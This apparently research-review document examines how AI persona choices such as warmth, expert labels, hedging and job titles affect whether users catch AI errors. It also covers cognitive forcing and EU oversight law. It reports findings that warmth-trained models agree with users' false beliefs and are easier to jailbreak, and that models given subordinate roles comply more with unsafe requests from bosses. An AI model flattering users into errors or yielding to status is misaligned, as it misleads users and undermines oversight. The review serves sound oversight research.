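The gap between 0.26 and 0.12 could easily be chance, and the paper gives no significance test for it. Random rankings of four items have a standard deviation of about 0.58, so with 31 people, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.15, roughly the same size as the 0.14 gap.

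Yazan and colleagues overstate this experiment's result on trust when they cite it as showing that people trust a warm AI more despite its worse guidance. Emotional trust was almost the same for the two advisers across all participants (5.15 and 5.04, p = 0.60). It was significantly higher for the extroverted one only among people whose preferences both advisers had understood reasonably well (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034).

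The most useful finding is that the extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative and uncertain ones. When the researchers read the conversations, they saw that it dwelt on an investment's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks. The personality had changed the advice as well as its tone, so users who made worse choices may have reasoned well from worse information.

Keeping the content fixed gives a different result. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that favoured a particular ranking, and ranked them again. Adapting the AI's style to the user's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings. Tailoring its arguments to the user's circumstances and values did affect them, raising the share of people who reconsidered from 35% to 59%, even though the recommendation and evidence stayed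 the same. The study doesn't directly test whether warmth makes people accept mistakes, because matching some users' personalities might mean being less warm, and no ranking was objectively right. Still, the result suggests that what an AI emphasises can matter more than how it sounds.

### When warmth changes the answers

The best evidence that friendliness can make an AI itself less reliable comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026). They had 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style, with the content meant to stay the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version.

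The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest in medicine (8.6 points) and smallest in general knowledge (4.9).

The extra errors depended on what else the user said:

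| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat. The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives a more dangerous example. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

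Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models gave shorter replies, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

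Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than retraining it to be warm. This matters because many personas consist only of instructions. But when users stated a false belief, warm instructions still lowered one model's performance by up to 14 points and another's by up to 12.

The university's press summary, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), makes the effect sound larger than it usually was. They write that warmth training makes chatbots up to 30% less accurate, but that is the worst case, and accuracy on plain questions fell by an average of 7.4 points. All five models date from 2024, and companies may now have better ways to train for warmth and accuracy together.

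Researchers have since examined whether the problem comes from warmth itself or from the examples used to teach it. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into harmful replies. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such effect on a standard set of harmful requests, so it may appear only under cleverer attacks. Cheung and Yang tried training on conversations in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm and calms things down, so that the model could learn to be kind without learning to give in. Their study concerns safety, so it doesn't replicate the accuracy result.

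### Friendly errors from a friendlier model

Yazan and colleagues kept the chatbot's initial answers the same and measured how users responded, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured answers without any users. In a real product, both effects could occur at once. Suppose an assistant gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and users accept 40% of those errors, or 8. If a warm tone raises acceptance to 58%, as in the earlier example, they accept about 12. If warmth training instead raises the number of errors to 27 and users stay as careful as before, they accept about 11. If both happen, they accept about 16, twice as many as at the start.

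The 20 errors and the 40% are invented figures, and the estimate for users is much less certain than the one for models. The two effects also need different tests. A company can measure its model's errors before and after a change of personality without recruiting anyone, provided that some test questions are written as if by users who are sad or mistaken. To find out whether users miss more errors, it has to plant the same mistakes in a friendly version and a plain one and compare how many of them people catch.

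## Does an expert label or a confident tone discourage challenge?

Users may also stop checking an AI because it seems competent. Even a persona with no authority over the user can seem competent because of a label such as "trained professional", a confident tone or a record of being right. A label can't show which answers are wrong because it is the same for all of them, whereas tone can change from one answer to the next and so could warn users about doubtful ones. A record helps only users who find out whether earlier answers were right.

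### The toddler and the trained professional

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues asked people to plan a trip by chatting with a travel bot. They told each participant that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional or a shrewd executive, or gave no description. The bot was really one of five customer-support workers, who didn't know which description the participant had read.

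The table shows average ratings out of 5. The first four rows come from the 140 people analysed in a study, and the last row comes from 80 others who only read a description.

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to help and cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
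| Interest in trying it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People were more drawn to bots with expert labels, but ended up happier with bots whose labels suggested less expertise. Khadpe and colleagues think people judge a system by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected.

The benefit may come more from the toddler label than from modest labels in general. In a second study of 120 people, average willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional. The "young student" (3.55) and "recent graduate" (3.45) scored hardly better than the professional. People may be pleasantly surprised when a bot described as a toddler can book flights, and they may also take the label as a joke.

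These studies measured liking and adoption, and participants didn't have to catch mistakes. The bot's main failing was also easy to see, because its replies made clear when it lacked the information people wanted. A wrong notice period in a contract is harder to notice, so someone who expects a professional won't be disappointed by it unless they check. People may therefore judge a "professional" bot harshly for obvious failures and still miss errors that they would have to check to find.

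Newer research has begun to separate the label from the advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated advice in each of the three styles with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Their ratings can show whether they respond to the word "expert" or to the way experts write, but not whether they notice errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a quiz experiment with a better measure of that. The researchers mixed a chatbot's false answers with correct ones, and scored people's ability to tell them apart separately from their general readiness to agree. But they varied the chatbot's politeness, not its label.

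### "I'm not sure, but..."

A few words of doubt can greatly reduce how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rate was 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses neither doubt nor certainty. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" (52%) and "fairly sure" (68%) could therefore be chance, but the gap between doubt and certainty is much too large to be.

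Wolczynski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that tested whether such wording reduces overreliance. In it, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems" for one of these groups, and with an impersonal phrase like "It's unclear, but it seems" for another. The third saw plain answers.

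First-person hedges, which can also make a persona seem feminine, lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. The impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without any AI did at least as well, at 74%, so first-person hedging recovered most of the accuracy that people lost by having access to an unreliable AI. Those without AI reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% among people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

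The benefit of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. In the first-person group, people accepted 56% of wrong answers without a hedge and 48% with one. For right answers, acceptance fell from 92% to 89%. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions. Hedging every answer is clearly worthwhile if the AI is right half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, though, hedging every answer would lead people to reject about 2.7 more right answers per 100 and only 0.8 more wrong ones. An accurate AI should therefore hedge only the answers most likely to be wrong. Even then, people may accept many of those answers, as they did with nearly half of the hedged errors here.

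*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were correct or incorrect. Sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Unlike an explanation from the same model, a source lets the user check the answer elsewhere.

### An adviser that sometimes stays silent

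An AI can also express doubt by giving no answer. In the personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight decisions. One group's AI gave advice on all eight, while the other group's AI showed "No advice available" for two of them, with instructions explaining that it gave advice when it judged its input beneficial. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received the same kind of advice.

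People who rated themselves as financially skilled switched in 53% of decisions if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, silence seemed to lower the rate slightly, from 73% to 68%, though that drop could be chance. The effect of silence depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy before seeing the advice didn't change it.

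Self-rated experts weren't significantly more confident in the advice of the AI that sometimes stayed silent, but they did report less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues favour this as the explanation, though they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The AI that always advised may also have irritated people. On the two decisions where the other AI stayed silent, it recommended an alternative good option even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that disagreement put people off, but there were only 115 self-rated experts across both groups.

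The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether silence helps people catch errors. The AI also stayed silent at random, so its silences carried no information about its reliability, yet the self-rated experts became more receptive to its advice. People would have good reason to accept more advice from a real system that stayed silent when it was likely to be wrong, because the advice it did give would be more accurate.

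### Wrong four times in a row

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people stop deferring to an adviser with a record of errors. People answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

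The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on that fifth question.

| Fifth question | Told the right answers after each chat? | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the person had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the person had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

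When people learned the right answers, they deferred much less to the AI that had misled them. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they deferred. The third and fourth rows are the most worrying for oversight, because the AI was always wrong on that question and people started out about 95% confident in the right answer. Even so, nearly half of those who had talked to a consistently wrong AI without feedback gave up the right answer.

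People were so unsure about those questions that the researchers estimate about 40% would have switched by chance, so the 61% overstates the AI's influence. Still, they rated this AI only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and then usually sided with it, another case where behaviour didn't match ratings.

Without feedback, people resisted some of the falsehoods. In the first four chats of the second experiment, they gave in to the always-right AI in 83% of disagreements and to the always-wrong one in 53%. But they didn't carry this doubt over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. An employee could likewise correct an assistant that misstates the notice period in a contract, then accept its next claim about the same contract.

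Much of the AI's persuasive effect came from its arguments. In the third experiment, people who saw only a one-line message with the AI's answer switched 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation. Appeals to authority don't seem to have helped the AI. They were rare, and the odds of success in conversations that contained one were only about 0.56 times the odds in those without. That link disappeared when the researchers accounted for other tactics, and the AI may have appealed to authority because it was already failing to persuade.

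The experiments can't show how well warnings work because they had no unwarned group for comparison. Every participant read that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. But the 89% in the table shows that people can still defer a great deal after such a warning. Encountering the AI's errors lowered deference only when someone pointed them out.

### Compared with a human adviser

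In the fourth experiment, people were advised by either GPT-5 or another participant, without being told which, and learned the right answer after each chat. Across all five questions, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. The gap was larger on the first question, before either adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them on that question, 83% switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's.

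A good record also helped only the AI. On the fifth question, people switched 90% of the time if the AI had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This doesn't show that people trust AI more than human experts. The human advisers were ordinary participants told to defend a randomly chosen answer, and they often argued badly even when that answer was right. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. No adviser in the experiment was always wrong, so it didn't test whether people forgive an AI that is always wrong more readily than a human who is.

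None of the four experiments paid participants for accuracy, and each consisted of five short chats in one sitting. Someone who has used an assistant at work for a year has more experience with it and more to lose from its mistakes. But in many jobs they would rarely get feedback as prompt and clear as the participants did.

### "What is your source?"

Outside the laboratory, people question chatbots fairly often. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and similar assistants, using a language model to classify each user's next message. In the 368,644 cases where the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% of users asked for support for the answer or disputed it, while the rest continued without visible doubt.

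Users were only slightly more likely to question an AI's answer when it showed signs of uncertainty. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. Applied to the average, these increases would raise the share of users who question an answer from about 29% to about 30%. In technical help, users checked uncertain answers more but challenged them less, perhaps because they took the uncertainty as an invitation to work through the problem together.

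Refusals and links to web pages were more strongly associated with both reactions. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation together predicted users' reactions better than the AI's wording did, though neither predicted them well. Conversations with a lot of questioning were more than twice as common in technical help as in writing. A likely reason is that code either runs or fails, which gives users the kind of feedback that mattered so much to Jones and colleagues' participants.

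AIs often sounded well sourced without giving users a source to check. Almost 32% of the answers contained language that seemed to appeal to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is uncertain because it comes from matching words and phrases. In a small check by Biswas and Lin, about two-thirds of the matches were right, which would lower the figure to about 21%, but the method may also have missed some cases. Some platforms' records may also have lost their links. Even so, the gap is large, and it matters because sources help people reject wrong answers.

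Conversation logs can't show whether the AI was right, so they can't distinguish justified objections from mistaken ones. They also miss users who look something up without saying so, or who give up and close the window. Someone who asks "are you sure?" may look careful, but is asking the same system that may have made the mistake. The logs also don't show that an AI's wording caused the user's reaction, since a hard question can make the AI hedge and the user doubt at the same time. The laboratory experiment on medical questions is better evidence that hedges change behaviour, while the logs suggest that the change is hard to detect among everything else that affects a conversation.

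### When a label deserves deference

Deferring to an expert is often sensible. Suppose a user is right on 60% of two-choice questions and an AI labelled "expert" is right on 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

chance that the AI is right when they disagree = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

Suppose a user who is right on 60% of two-option questions disagrees with an AI labelled an expert, and their errors are independent. If the AI is more accurate than the user, the user should usually defer. If the AI is also right on only 60% of questions, the chance that it is right when they disagree falls to 0.5, and deferring is no better than tossing a coin. If the AI's accuracy is 50%, the chance falls to 0.4, and the user should trust their own answer. The label is therefore worth following only if AIs that carry it are more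 accurate than the user.

A human title such as "doctor" gives some assurance of expertise, because it requires years of training and the law punishes impostors. A company can call a chatbot a "senior adviser" without showing that it has any expertise. Even an honest label describes only average accuracy, so it can justify deferring in general but can't help a user identify which answers are wrong.

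California's law AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies from using terms, letters or phrases in an AI's advertising or functions that imply its health advice comes from a licensed human professional. The state's professional licensing boards can act against violations.

The law bars health chatbots from posing as doctors, however accurate they are. This removes a false reason to defer to them, but the law doesn't test their accuracy, and it still allows an inaccurate chatbot to give advice in a tone of complete certainty. The evidence about wording and arguments suggests that much of the deference may remain after the title is removed.

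## How should a persona be designed so that users check and challenge it?

An employer that wants staff to catch a wrong notice period given by its AI assistant can change how the assistant presents itself or how staff review its answers. Changing the assistant's name or tone is easier because nobody has to work differently. Review procedures take more effort, but some of the clearest evidence on catching an AI's errors comes from one of them.

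### Persona choices and their costs

In the table, "tested" means researchers varied the feature and scored how people handled wrong answers. "Inferred" means the case for the feature rests on related findings. "Untested" means the experiments discussed so far didn't measure how the feature affects people's ability to catch errors, although others may have.

| Design choice | Status | Effect on checking | Cost |
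|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-ambiguous voice | Untested | None known | People tend to like it less |
| Voice the user picks | Untested | Unknown | Users may pick the voice they are least inclined to doubt |
| "Tool" instead of "employee" | Tested | Managers caught more errors, but only at firms with AI on the organisation chart | Fewer requests for a second review |
| Plain manner instead of warm | Tested | People accepted fewer wrong answers | Probably more rejection of right answers, and less liking |
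| Stated uncertainty | Tested | People accepted fewer wrong answers | Some rejection of right answers |
| Invitation to disagree | Inferred | Probably small if it appears on every answer | May prompt objections to right answers |
| Named person who answers for the output | Inferred | Probably more careful checking by that person | Slower work, and blame for someone who may have no time to check |

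The evidence gives no reason to choose a male or a female voice to make people more careful. A company can choose the voice for other reasons, such as not wanting every assistant to sound like an obliging woman. Letting users pick would serve that purpose, but it would make the company's own data harder to interpret, because people who choose different voices may also differ in how carefully they check.

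The experiments with a consistently wrong adviser couldn't show whether a general reminder to question the AI helps, because every participant got one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) comes closer to testing this. Its 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities from pictures, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came in one of three modified forms, including one with a disclaimer about relying on it. The modifications reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice.

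A specific question may work better than a general invitation to disagree. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which users got better at telling flawed claims from sound ones when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. An assistant reviewing a contract could give the user something to check by asking "Clause 4 gives thirty days but clause 9 gives sixty, so which applies?" instead of saying "feel free to disagree". But it can only ask this if it has noticed the conflict.

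The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, among other factors, so naming a responsible person might help. The person named should be whoever checks the work, and they need the time and authority to reject it. If a reviewer sees that a colleague answers for the contract, the reviewer may relax, much as some managers seem to have done with ALEX-3.

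An employer that has to choose now could reasonably start with a plain-spoken tool that expresses uncertainty only about doubtful answers and shows the reviewer's name beside the approval button. That combination is untested, and the benefits of each feature may not add together.

### Answering before looking

Cognitive forcing means making people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Clinicians already use methods such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs to do this.

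Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

The researchers tried three kinds of forcing. Some people had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. Another group had no AI.

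| Measure | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right one when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Forcing made up only about half of the difference.

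It also didn't raise accuracy overall. The AI was wrong on three of every twelve scored questions. A rough calculation from the rounded averages suggests that right choices on the other nine fell from about 72% to about 67%. People seem to have caught more errors but benefited less from good advice.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also said they trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it, but both differences could be due to chance. The paper's summary describes a sharper trade-off, with people giving the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The evidence for that trade-off is mainly correlational, as people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

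The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than a 30-second wait. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage made no significant difference, so some ways of stating uncertainty may not have the same effect as "I'm not sure, but...".

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that cognitive forcing may mostly help people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly at choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. But on spotting the ingredient to remove, they gained 21 percentage points and everyone else gained 17, so support for the warning depends a lot on the measure.

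### Does it still work?

A newer trial found no advantage in having doctors answer before they saw the AI's analysis. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the AI from the start. The others wrote down their own assessment first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two, and could revise their answers.

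Doctors who answered before using the AI scored 82% on average and those who had it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and next steps, the answer-first group scored 8.9% lower (p = 0.026). They also took 57 seconds longer per case, which could be chance, but the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure. In the answer-first group, 98% enjoyed working with the tool, compared with 96% of the others.

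This makes sense because the AI scored 87% alone, while doctors using ordinary resources scored 75%. A doctor who kept a first answer was often keeping the worse one. The overall scores mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether answering first helped doctors catch its mistakes. They do show that answering first can lower doctors' scores more as models improve.

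In the study by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted their own answers into the chat with the case. The researchers noticed that the AI's second opinion seemed to lean on those answers, despite instructions to analyze the case independently. A company that asks staff to answer first should therefore hide their answers from the AI until it has given its own.

Answering before seeing the AI's output may reassure the people affected by a decision, whether or not it improves accuracy. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations disliked doctors' use of diagnostic AI, except when the doctor formed an independent judgment before looking at its output.

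Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried cognitive forcing on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks in which an AI had produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans contained an error that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

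The question about assumptions reduced overreliance significantly only when compared with the what-if question, not with clicking "Proceed", although it is described in the summary as the most effective. Judging by the reported statistics, even that comparison counted each person's three verdicts on flawed drafts as if they came from three different people. People rated the what-if question as more helpful, although the group given it accepted flawed work most often. None of the exercises significantly changed how demanding people found the tasks.

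A further analysis, which did account for repeated verdicts, seems to show that the assumptions question made people less accurate than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). But in that analysis the order of all four groups is the reverse of the raw averages, and people also appear to do better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, again the reverse. Most likely, someone coded accurate and inaccurate verdicts the wrong way round. If so, the question more than doubled the odds of an accurate review. Until Ghosh and colleagues clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

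Giving people more information can also help them check the AI without changing its persona, but it may only make the AI more persuasive. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was unsure, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. Accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. It rose by 17 points when the AI's suggestions were right but by only 5 points when the AI was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

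In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. When people could see what the AI had concluded from each source, they followed correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The second difference could be due to chance. People took agreement between the two sources as proof that the AI was right, although it was no more accurate when they agreed.

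Forcing therefore has the best result on catching errors among these procedures, but that result comes from a 2021 study that used an artificial task and an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The persona experiments used other tasks, so their effects aren't directly comparable with this result.

### A job title can change the model too

A persona is usually an instruction to the model, such as "You are a junior analyst", and it may change how the model behaves. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) tested this by giving six language models roles from 14 unequal pairs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef, and having the models talk to each other.

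The roles changed how most of the models spoke. GPT-5 used words like "I" and "my" about 50% more often as the subordinate than as the boss (1.15% of its words against 0.77%), and it used "we" and "our" less. People show the same pattern. The models also adapted their style to their partners. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* gives the impression that subordinates did this more than bosses, but the difference wasn't significant.

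The researchers then had one model try to change the other's mind, or ask it for something it should refuse. Some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke. The table shows how often the other model gave in.

| Model | Persuaded by subordinate | Persuaded by boss | Complied with subordinate | Complied with boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
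| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |

All six models gave in more often to a boss. The differences are small, and another copy of GPT-5 did the scoring, agreeing with human raters about four times in five. The model's rank and its partner's rank changed together, so the results can't show which one mattered. No humans took part in the conversations.

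Still, this suggests that a subordinate persona isn't automatically safer. A "junior analyst" might correctly say that the notice period is sixty days, then back down when its manager insists on thirty, in which case the manager's challenge would make the contract worse. One of the researchers, quoted in Dolan's (2026) *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, says that an AI deployed as a nurse or paralegal inherits the social pressures of that position.

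Instructions can suppress the effect of status, but they may also make a model too hard to persuade. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 not to let status influence it, unsafe compliance fell to 0.3% or less with either partner, but persuasion also fell below 2%, whoever was arguing. An assistant that almost nobody can persuade might reject a user's valid correction as firmly as a mistaken one. The smaller open models responded much less to the same instruction. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, still gave in to a boss's arguments 20.7% of the time.

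### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

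These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation published in July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the law firm Garrigues, they now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 doesn't mention names, voices, genders or job titles. A company could give a high-risk system a warm female voice or call it a senior adviser without breaking any explicit rule in that article. But if a persona made people much worse at catching errors, a regulator could argue that those people were no longer overseeing the system effectively. This argument is an inference from the text, and the regulator would need evidence about the particular persona to support it.

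Many assistants also fall outside the article. A chatbot that summarises commercial contracts probably isn't high-risk, but an AI manager that evaluates workers probably is. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that a separate duty to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot wasn't postponed and has applied since August 2026. A bank can still call its chatbot Ellie if it tells customers that Ellie is a chatbot.

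The emphasis on awareness is a weak point, because people can notice an error and still go along with it. In the pretend kitchen, five people noticed that the robot had handed them the wrong ingredient and used it anyway. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that putting a human in the workflow isn't enough, and suggests measures such as making doctors explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters a patient's record. But people could get used to clicking a confirmation box without reading it.

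### Testing a persona before launch

A company can test whether a persona weakens oversight by giving different personas the same right and wrong answers. To compare Ellie with the formal senior adviser, for example, it would write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of contract questions. It would randomly assign each person a persona and randomise which answer they see to each question. It would then record how often people override wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

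The wording of the answers should stay the same across personas unless the company is testing manner, because a job title might change the model's answers as well as people's reactions to them. A separate test should measure the model's own errors under each persona and include messages in which a user wrongly insists that the model has made a mistake.

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose people override 50% of wrong answers with one persona and 43% with the other, and each person judges one wrong answer. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

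people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.43 × 0.57) / (0.50 − 0.43)² ≈ 790

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number of people.

Asking each person to judge several wrong answers reduces that number, but not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. If each person judges k wrong answers, and ρ is the correlation between two such decisions by the same person:

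people per group = 790 × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

| Wrong answers per person | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 | 790 | 790 |
| 5 | 190 | 280 | 470 |
| 10 | 110 | 220 | 430 |
| 20 | 80 | 190 | 410 |

If each person judges ten wrong answers and the correlation between one person's decisions (ρ) is 0.2, the company needs about 220 people per persona. If it treated the ten decisions as independent, it would recruit only 79 per persona and could easily miss the effect. Having each person judge more answers can't reduce the number needed below 790 × ρ, or about 160 here.

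A pilot study would estimate ρ. It is probably well above zero, because most people in the warm chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues either looked something up for every question or never did.

Planting more errors makes the session longer. If the real assistant is right 80% of the time, ten wrong answers need forty right ones alongside them. Cutting the right answers to save time would make the AI look unreliable and put people on their guard.

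A study also needs a separate sample-size calculation for right answers. Suppose a new persona raises overrides of wrong answers from 43% to 50%, but also raises rejections of right answers from 10% to 13%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would catch 1.4 more errors per 100 answers and reject 2.4 more correct ones. The new persona would then do more harm than good, unless a missed error is much worse than a needless rejection. Detecting the increase in rejections would take about 1,770 people per group if each made one decision, or about 390 if each made forty and the correlation between one person's decisions was 0.2. A test with 220 people per group would probably detect the increase in overrides of wrong answers but could well miss the increase in rejections of right ones.

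The same experiment could compare the effect of the persona with the effect of having people answer before they see the AI's answer. Half of the people with each persona would answer first, and the other half would see the AI's answer at once. This needs no extra people, because both comparisons would use everyone. But testing whether the persona matters less when people answer first would take about four times as many people, if that reduction were also seven points.
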